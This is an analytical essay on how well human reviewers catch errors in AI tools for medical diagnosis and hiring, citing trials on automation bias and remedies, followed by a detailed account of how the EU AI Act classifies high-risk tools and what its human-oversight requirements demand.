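A language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis, and those reasons may help a doctor spot the error or may persuade her to accept it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the recommendations unaltered, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

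Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The difference for the leading diagnosis alone was 18.3 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the flawed group's advice was error-free in half of the cases. Reading a wrong recommendation therefore probably had a larger effect than these averages show.

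Every physician had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness did not prevent the bias among these physicians.

Every group in this trial used AI, so the results can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below a baseline without AI.

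Less experienced doctors may benefit most from AI advice and also be most vulnerable to its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A hospital that gives a language model to its junior doctors for this benefit is also relying on the people least likely to notice when the model is wrong.

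### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that allowed a comparison of people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination's results were worse for making decisions than for creating content.

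Combining people with AI tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that improving the model may therefore worsen the joint result. One reason, which follows from the review formula, is that once the AI is much more accurate than its reviewer, most of their disagreements will be the reviewer's mistakes.

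Studies of language models have since had mixed results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to the summary in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although it performed well on its own. A later trial on patient care found a modest improvement, and other recent work suggests larger improvements when physicians have training or the AI is part of a collaborative workflow.

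These trials mainly compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool, but it doesn't show whether doctors improve on the tool's output. A hospital needs to know that if it presents doctors as the safeguard against the tool's errors.

### People screening job applicants

Errors are harder to define in hiring because two applicants may suit a job equally well. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) used similarly qualified candidates to measure how much biased AI recommendations influence people's choices. They gave 528 people in the US a job description, five CVs and four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified men whose work histories earlier raters had judged similar. Two of them were white, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending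 on the version. The fifth candidate was unqualified.

Each participant did this once without AI and three times with recommendations from a simulated AI. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants chose more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|---|
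| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Total bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Total bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. When the AI recommended only one group, they resisted slightly but still followed its recommendations about nine times in ten. Results for low-paid jobs were similar. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

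The experiment shows that a biased tool can determine which of several similar applicants are chosen, even when a person makes every choice. It doesn't show that people would accept an obviously weak candidate because software recommended him. Following the AI did not make these shortlists less qualified, and the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. The researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which participants chose that candidate.

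#### From online participants to working recruiters

Participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes of work. They would never meet the people they chose, answer to a manager or face a discrimination claim. Working recruiters have stronger reasons to be careful and months to notice that a tool favours one group, but they also have hundreds more CVs to review and a deadline. Prior hiring experience did not predict participants' choices, which is some reason to expect professionals to behave similarly. But this result was exploratory, and Wilson, Sim and colleagues recommend studying experienced recruiters.

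Earlier studies of recruiters had mixed results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites one study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. It also cites experiments by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If he is right, an employer that buys a more accurate tool may find that its reviewers pay less attention and catch a smaller share of the tool's errors.

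#### Recruiters at work

Kaya and Bogers also provide rare field evidence, from 58,765 vacancies at the Danish job portal Jobindex, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore. Names, photos and gender are hidden. The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal chances.

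| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the list had the most balanced results, but they chose when to use it, often based on a vacancy's difficulty and sector. The main measure doesn't adjust for the kind of job, so if recruiters used the list less for jobs such as plumber and electrician, the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 could reflect the jobs rather than the method.

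A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, the software's top recommendations scored 0.71, the candidates recruiters picked from the list scored 0.79, and those they later found through their own searches scored 0.88. Recruiters' choices from the list therefore reduced the software's imbalance but didn't remove it. Jobindex doesn't know who was hired, so the study can't show whether recruiters also corrected mistakes about who could do the job.

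Another field study found that AI information can help recruiters choose better candidates. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, randomly assigned 1,108 applicants for technical jobs who had completed an AI interview either to recruiters who saw a report on the interview or to recruiters who saw only the CV and a CV score. A hiring manager who didn't know which group each candidate came from then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The estimate is imprecise (a difference of 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5), and two of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI interviewer.

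Each report included a link to the video and transcript, but recruiters typically didn't open it. They chose better candidates without checking the report against its source. Skipping this check may have been reasonable, since an independent expert agreed with 96.1% of the AI's skill classifications in a sample of 60 interviews. But these recruiters would have been unlikely to notice if the AI had begun to misjudge people.

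Evidence on overrides by working managers is less favorable. Zhao and Wei cite a study of 15 service-sector firms by Hoffman and colleagues, in which managers who appeared to override a job test's recommendations more often hired people who left sooner on average. This suggests that many of the overrides were mistakes, although the managers may have had aims other than keeping people longer. Zhao and Wei caution that such studies don't establish that less human discretion is always better.

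None of these field studies planted known errors in recruiters' lists, so they can't supply a value of d for hiring.

### Losing skill through using AI

The experiments so far measure reviewers at one point in time. If regular use of AI weakens their skill, they may catch fewer errors each year.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

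Critics object that the study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Doctors also performed more colonoscopies overall after they began using AI, so fatigue could explain part of the fall. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would matter just as much to the patient but might be easier to reverse.

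The study is a good reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of permanent deskilling. A centre could schedule some sessions without AI and compare detection rates over several years. This would also show how well its doctors would cope if the software failed.

### Which remedies work

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a radiologist records her own opinion before seeing the AI's, the AI cannot influence it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

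When a reviewer agrees with the AI less often, d rises if she rejects more wrong advice, but f rises if she also rejects more correct advice. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, one extra percentage point of f cancels out 19 extra points of d. Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice can therefore make the final decisions worse if it only makes the reviewer more attached to her own answer. It is most useful when she is about as accurate as the software and makes different mistakes. It also records her unaided judgement, which is needed to measure how much the AI changed it.

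#### Explanations and warnings

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of AI recommendations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with 92 radiologists, neither extra explanatory information nor attempts to prime their attitudes towards AI did much to stop them from following wrong suggestions on mammograms.

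*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a more encouraging result. Step-by-step reasoning from a language model improved radiologists' accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI, a larger gain than from a diagnosis alone or a list of alternative diagnoses. This reasoning gives doctors specific claims to check against the image, whereas a highlighted region mostly shows which part of the image influenced the software's output.

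A general warning that an AI system is unreliable does little to stop reviewers from following its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

#### Showing uncertainty

A warning about a particular case seems to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the output of three language models from different families.

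Physicians with this display scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from the effect of the traffic light. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error. If all three share the first model's mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than no light.

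#### Planted test cases

Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many threats they detect. A hospital could do the same by adding wrong outputs to an AI tool's results and removing them before they affect a patient.

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,200 cases a day and one in 100 contains a planted error. After 20 working days she has seen 240 planted errors, enough to estimate a d of 40% to within about six points. To measure f, the hospital would also need outputs confirmed to be correct. Without f, it might reward a reviewer for rejecting everything. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which the 2005 search experiment suggests would help people notice them. Whether planted errors make doctors or recruiters better at catching real AI errors is still largely untested.

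#### Second readers

The effect of a second reviewer depends on how the two opinions are combined. The table shows this for the earlier example, with 50 errors per 1,000 cases and reviewers who each correct 40% of them, assuming the reviewers make mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | Errors if each reviewer's f is 1% | Errors if each reviewer's f is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 50 |
| One reviewer | 39.5 | 58.5 |
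| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 36.9 | 74.1 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 42.1 | 42.9 |

When either of two reviewers can overturn the software, adding the second reviewer slightly improves the results of careful reviewers but makes those of careless reviewers much worse. Requiring both to agree before overturning it catches fewer errors but prevents almost all wrongful overrides. Germany's screening programme tries to get both benefits by letting either radiologist raise a suspicion and having a conference decide whether to act on it.

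If two reviewers both see the same AI output first, their judgements are not independent, so the second will usually add less benefit than an independent reviewer would. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, also shows that a programme can do well with a single reader for most scans.

### When oversight makes a flawed tool acceptable

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, an ability people have not shown. His more serious charge is that such policies can do harm by helping flawed algorithms get approved. An agency can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend by promising that an official will check the results, and can then blame the official if something goes wrong.

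In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing because it makes a system sound safe without disclosing what the person does. The phrase suits a robot whose operator receives sensor data and sends instructions back, but a decision about an applicant usually has no such return path. The phrase also blurs the difference between being informed and being in control, so a recruiter who only receives a copy of the ranking may seem to control it. The researchers offer no new data, but they end with a useful question: what effect does having the person there have, and what is the evidence for it?

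Defenders of oversight can reply that these criticisms apply to badly designed review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) cite four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which exhaustion can undermine), and the motivation to do the job well. Many of the failures described above involve people who lacked at least one of these.

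Workshops run by Faas and colleagues illustrate how easily an organisation can design oversight badly. Small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

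Some evidence supports this reply. The traffic-light display improved physicians' performance when some of the advice was wrong, and Danish recruiters made an unbalanced list more balanced. A person may also notice a gross failure that an average error rate does not reveal, such as a scan filed under the wrong patient's name. Removing the reviewer would prevent the errors she adds, but it would also remove that protection.

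But the reply shows only that review can work, while Green objects that organisations claim the benefit without checking whether their own review works. He proposes that agencies, before adopting an algorithm, justify its use and produce evidence for the planned form of oversight, subject to public approval. Hospitals and employers could produce that evidence by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them and by following up cases where reviewers overrode the tool. Until they have such results, they should judge a tool by how well it performs alone, without counting on a reviewer to make up for its weaknesses.

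## How the EU AI Act decides which tools are high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, a tool's risk category depends on what the tool is and what its provider intends it for. A vendor can't lower that category by promising that a person will check the output. Human review is one of the requirements that apply once a tool is classed as high-risk. This order makes sense given how many errors reviewers miss, because otherwise a vendor could avoid the requirements by promising a safeguard that nobody had tested.

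Article 6 provides two routes to high-risk status. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, set out how the Commission interprets them:

- Under Article 6(1), a tool is high-risk if it is a product that falls under one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale.
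- Under Article 6(2), a tool is high-risk if Annex III lists its intended use. Recruitment is on the list.

The consultation on the draft guidelines closed in July, but the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission has promised the final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow them.

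### Regulated products and Rule 11

The first route relies on existing product law. One of the laws in Annex I is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Manufacturers of class I software can normally declare for themselves that it meets the rules. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, must examine the software first.

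Rule 11 of the Regulation determines the class of most medical software:

| What the software does | Class | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes |
| Informs decisions that could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention | IIb | Yes |
| Informs decisions that could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III | Yes |
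| Monitors bodily processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs if a change could mean immediate danger | Yes |
| Anything else | I | No |

AI software that reads mammograms informs a diagnosis, so it is in class IIa at least. A missed cancer can be fatal, which is an argument for a higher class. The software is high-risk under the AI Act in either case, because it is a regulated product that a notified body must assess.

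A class IIa device counts as medium-risk under EU medical device law but high-risk under the AI Act, because the two laws use the word "risk" differently. The European Commission points out that the Act does not change a product's own risk profile. When a hospital buys a "high-risk" mammogram reader, the label therefore means that the device needs outside assessment, not that it is unusually dangerous.

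Software can also be high-risk by this route as a safety component of another product. It is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or limit harm, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, software that adjusts the X-ray dose on a mammography machine to get sharper images would probably be a safety component, because an error could expose women to too much radiation. The same test applies whether the software is built into the machine or added in a later update.

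The hardest question on this route is often whether a tool is a medical device at all. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) describes the disagreement over AI scribes, which record an appointment and draft the medical notes. Some have concluded that a scribe isn't a device if the doctor reviews and confirms each draft. Opinion now seems to be moving towards treating scribes as devices, and even as devices that a notified body must assess. Human review can therefore still affect whether a tool is high-risk on this route, but only by affecting how device law classifies it.

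### Uses listed in Annex III

Annex III names eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, and lists particular uses within each. Three entries matter most for hospitals and employers:

- Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, in particular targeting job adverts, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates.
- Point 4(b) covers decisions about working terms, promotion and dismissal, the allocation of tasks on the basis of behaviour or personal traits, and the monitoring and evaluation of staff.
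- Point 5(d) covers the classification of emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services and the triage of emergency patients.

Point 4(a) therefore reaches back to the first stage of hiring, the choice of who sees an advert.

The list is exhaustive, so a tool can have serious consequences for people and still fall outside it. For private health insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing. Software that advises an insurer to refuse payment for a treatment does not seem to be on the list. A tool that ranks patients on a hospital's waiting list for routine operations is not emergency triage, so it would be high-risk only if it were a medical device that needed assessment by a notified body.

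#### What the provider intends

The classification depends on the use the provider intends, not on how well the tool works or whether anyone has started using it. The provider must classify the tool before putting it on the market. Legal 500 notes that excluding a high-risk use in the terms of use doesn't help if the provider's marketing promotes that use. For example, a firm that advertises software for "finding your best candidates" can't avoid point 4(a) by forbidding customers to use it for selection.

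A general-purpose chatbot may have no listed high-risk use when its provider releases it. If an employer then sets it up to rank applicants, Article 25 can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with that role's duties.

#### Why a human decision-maker changes nothing

In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a tool falls under Annex III. Adding a person to the process doesn't change that purpose. The American test for medical software, by contrast, depends partly on whether a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation.

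Hiring software is high-risk whether an employer has recruiters read every CV and glance at the software's scores at the end or lets the software send rejections overnight. Providers could object that the rule treats very different arrangements alike, but they usually can't know which kind of employer will buy their product. High-risk status means the tool has to meet requirements, some of which depend on how much it does by itself, but it does not ban either use.

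Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes the draft somewhat differently, with the key consideration being how much a system actually influences employment decisions. However, influence matters mainly at the next step, when a provider claims an exemption.

### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a tool with a listed use as not high-risk if the tool meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission explains that such tools typically do not materially influence the decision. It interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights. Most of its examples concern public offices:

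| Exemption | A tool that could qualify | A tool that could not |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Converts scanned visa documents into text and files them in fixed folders | Ranks or hides documents, or labels some "less useful" |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in finished work | Proposes a substantially different solution |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Shows that a completed eligibility check differs from earlier ones, and gives the details | Infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
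| (d) Preparatory task | Finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommends how to decide the claim |

These exemptions apply only to uses listed in Annex III. The German mammogram tool can't be exempted because it is high-risk as a medical device under Article 6(1), even though it shows its alert after the radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious, which might look like improving a completed human activity.

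Exemption (c) allows software the largest role. The software can compare a person's finished assessment with earlier ones, and she may change her mind because of the comparison. But she has to review the case properly, looking again at what she originally considered as well as at the software's finding. Clicking "confirm" next to a suggested correction would not be enough.

Vendors of advisory software are most likely to claim exemption (d), arguing that their tool only helps prepare for a human decision. The Commission rejects this argument in paragraph 108 if the software produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. Only general information, such as a relevant guideline, counts as preparatory. Most decision-support systems are designed to produce a score or recommendation about a particular person, so they don't qualify for this exemption.

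#### Profiling

A tool that profiles people is not exempt, even if it meets one of the conditions. The AI Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. AI systems always involve automated processing, so a provider has to examine whether the tool uses personal data and whether it does so to evaluate a person.

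Predicting from a CV how well someone will do a job is clearly profiling, but sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily, because it needn't involve any judgement about them. Recruiters can be profiled as well as applicants. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. Under the definition above, that evaluation is profiling.

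The profiling rule allows few exemptions in hiring. Software that judges applicants can't be exempt, however minor its role, though software that moves, converts or files applications still can be.

#### Tools that work together

A provider might try to avoid high-risk status by splitting a ranking tool into parts that might each look procedural, such as one that extracts data, one that compares skills and one that adds up the points. The European Commission therefore assesses linked systems as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The parts then lose any exemption they would have had on their own.

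The rule makes sense because a part that only extracts data can still make an error that spoils a ranking. A part can keep its exemption if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed or structure an output that materially influences the decision.

The draft is less clear about agents. Under paragraph 75, an agent's linked actions count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 could be read more broadly, to deny the exemption to any tool that is part of a complex interconnected system, such as an agentic one. The narrower reading seems more sensible, since connecting an agent that books meeting rooms to a calendar doesn't make it more dangerous. The Commission could easily clarify this in the final version.

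#### Who checks the claim

Providers assess for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document the assessment before they put the tool on the market, and they must register the tool. The weakness of self-assessment is that providers save money by claiming an exemption. But authorities can use the registrations to find claims to examine, and under Article 80 they can fine a provider that misclassified a tool to avoid the requirements.

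### Six tools classified

To classify a tool, a provider can ask four questions in order. Is it a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, or a safety component of such a product? Does Annex III list its intended use? If only the second answer is yes, does an exemption apply? Does profiling or a link to another system remove the exemption?

| Tool | Needs a notified body? | Use in Annex III? | Exemption? | Result |
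|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | Yes, class IIa or higher | No | Not available on this route | High-risk |
| Hospital rota planner | No, it has no medical purpose | Only if it judges staff or decides their working terms | Not needed for a simple planner | Usually not high-risk |
| Emergency triage tool | Probably, as it informs treatment | Yes, point 5(d) | No, it evaluates each patient | High-risk |
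| CV format converter | No | Yes, if sold for recruitment | Yes, (a) | Not high-risk by itself |
| Applicant ranker | No | Yes, point 4(a) | No, it profiles applicants | High-risk |
| Interview-scheduling agent | No | Yes, if sold for recruitment | Yes, (a), if it only books times | Depends on its other tasks |

**Hospital rota planner.** Software that fills night shifts using nurses' availability, contracted hours and qualifications isn't high-risk. It has no medical purpose, even though a bad rota can harm patients, and Annex III doesn't list hospital staffing. The software would be high-risk if it learned that one nurse often calls in sick on Mondays and gave her fewer shifts, because it would then be profiling her and allocating work based on her behaviour, which point 4(b) covers.

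Even the simple version might count as high-risk. *AI In HR* lists tools for "task allocation or workforce management" as typical high-risk examples, which is broader than the wording of point 4(b). Shifts can also affect pay, so a nurse might argue that the software makes decisions about her working terms. A hospital would be wise to ask the vendor for written reasons for its classification.

A tool that decides which emergency department patients a doctor should see first is high-risk under Annex III. It probably also needs assessment by a notified body under Rule 11, because it informs treatment decisions. Neither route depends on whether a triage nurse can change the order. The provider can't claim that the tool is preparatory, because it evaluates each patient's condition. That evaluation is also profiling, because health is one of the personal aspects listed in the definition.

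A **CV format converter** turns CVs in different layouts into a standard form. The Act gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The converter doesn't evaluate applicants, so it isn't profiling them. It would lose the exemption if it left out sections it rated as unimportant or estimated how senior each applicant was.

Whether the converter is exempt also depends on how the converted CVs are used. It can stay exempt if a recruiter reads them, but if they go into a ranking tool as part of one product, the whole product is high-risk. The classification is less clear when an employer buys a converter and a ranker from different companies and connects them itself, because the vendors may not have intended the combination. The employer may then have to consider whether it has become the provider of the combined system.

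The European Commission's *AI Act* page names CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. None of the exemptions fits a tool that ranks applicants. A score is a judgement, so ranking isn't a narrow procedural task, and evaluating each applicant is more than a preparatory task.

A tool that ranks job applicants would remain high-risk even if recruiters read every application and recorded their choices before the ranking appeared. The human assessment would come first, as exemptions (b) and (c) require, but a new ranking does more than refine that assessment or compare it with past decisions. The tool also profiles applicants, which would keep it high-risk even if it met one of the conditions.

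An interview-scheduling agent performs a procedural task if a recruiter gives it eight names and it finds a time for each. If the employer then lets it invite everyone who scores above 70 in a ranking tool, the agent still only sends invitations, but together the two systems determine who gets an interview. The Commission would therefore treat them as one high-risk system.

An intermediate version is harder to classify. The agent might offer the best times to whoever replies first, or drop a candidate after two unanswered messages. Neither step evaluates anyone's ability to do the job, but the dropped candidate loses her chance of an interview. A cautious provider would keep the agent's task procedural by having it report unanswered messages to the recruiter instead of removing anyone.

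### When the requirements start to apply

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses. The amendment that postponed them, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and took effect on 27 July 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), published on 3 December, gives the current dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as the applicant ranker.
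- 2 August 2028 for products under the laws in Annex I, such as the mammogram reader.

The triage tool is on both routes, and the safer course for its provider is to prepare for the earlier date.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The new dates apply even if the remaining standards aren't ready.

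If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's requirements do not apply unless the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore buy a ranking tool in November 2027 and use it for years without the tool having to meet the requirements. The same could be true of a mammogram reader on sale before August 2028, but such software rarely stays the same for long, so it will matter a great deal to manufacturers whether a new version counts as a significant change.

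### The proposal to move medical devices

The AI tool that reads mammograms may never have to meet the full requirements directly, although medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, where all the requirements for high-risk systems apply. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the European Commission notes that only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 of the Act apply. The other requirements have to come through the law for each kind of product.

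In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a wider reform of device law. An AI tool that reads mammograms would still be classed as high-risk, but the Act's rules, such as those on data quality and human oversight, would no longer apply to it directly.

On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee supports removing requirements that duplicate device law and wants the Commission to write tailored rules for AI devices. It also wants hospitals and other health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

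#### For and against

The argument for the move is that device law already requires clinical evaluation, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, and a notified body checks the riskier products. A second set of requirements costs money and may delay useful tools. The device industry pressed for an exclusion while the EU was negotiating the Omnibus. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports similar calls from a panel at a conference of regulatory specialists in Barcelona.

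The AI Act already addresses part of this complaint by letting manufacturers build its checks into the risk and quality management systems they run for device law, so they don't have to do everything twice. How much work this saves will depend on whether the standards for the two laws are compatible, and most of the AI standards don't exist yet.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned on the day of the vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members include notified bodies, which earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable. Device law deals mainly with whether a product is safe and works as claimed, and much less with whether the radiologist using it has the time, training and authority to disagree with it. The committee's request for oversight rules suggests that it sees this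 gap too. The argument for merging paperwork is therefore stronger than the argument for removing the oversight requirements before anything has replaced them.

The move would also produce odd results. Section B's limit applies to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). An emergency triage tool is also high-risk under Annex III, so on the Act's present wording it would apparently keep the full requirements while the mammogram reader lost them.

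#### A new Rule 11

A separate part of the reform could take some medical software out of the high-risk category. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that the Commission wants to rewrite Rule 11 so that software's class depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight its output carries. Software that informs care in non-serious situations would fall into class I. It would then need no notified body, so it would no longer meet the second condition of Article 6(1).

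This change might benefit a tool that recommends a cream for mild acne, but almost certainly not a mammogram reader, because cancer is a serious condition. The overall effect may be small, since Arnold & Porter does not expect the Parliament's draft report to put much more software in class I (*Virtual And Digital Health Digest*, 2026).

The full Parliament was due to vote on the reform between 14 and 17 December 2026. It would then have to negotiate the final text with the Council, which represents the member states. Until the two agree on a change, manufacturers of mammogram readers have to plan for the full requirements to apply from August 2028.

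## What high-risk status requires of human review

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk ranking tool to build software that people can oversee effectively, and the employer to appoint people who can oversee it. Somebody must be able to notice when the ranking goes wrong and have the power to correct it. The employer does not have to make a person read every application, so a recruiter may close a vacancy with 360 of 400 CVs unopened.

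Article 14 sets out the provider's duty and Article 26 the deployer's. Besides moving the dates, the July 2026 amendment simplified documentation for smaller companies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Organisations should check every clause of the 2024 text against a version that marks the changes, such as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

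### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the two running examples, they could mean the following:

| Clause | Ability | Mammogram tool | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Know which machines and kinds of image the provider tested it on | Know which languages and CV layouts it reads badly |
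| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Know that a "normal" tag can make a tumour easier to overlook | Know that a low score can put her off a good CV |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know how likely cancer is at each risk score | Know whether 71 is really better than 69 |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Recall a woman whose scan the tool tagged "normal" | Interview someone from the bottom of the list |
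| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switch it off and return to ordinary double reading | Hold every rejection that has not gone out |

Clause (b) requires the least. A provider could try to satisfy it with a training video and an on-screen warning, although 20 hours of training did not stop physicians in the Pakistani trial from following planted errors.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, ask more of providers. With staff from the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and the annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The questions are for companies that build recruitment software on another company's language model, and nobody has yet evaluated them with users. Providers must say whether the software can abstain when it is very uncertain and which design choices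 counter over-reliance, such as showing several possible outputs instead of one, so a provider with only a warning label would have little to answer.

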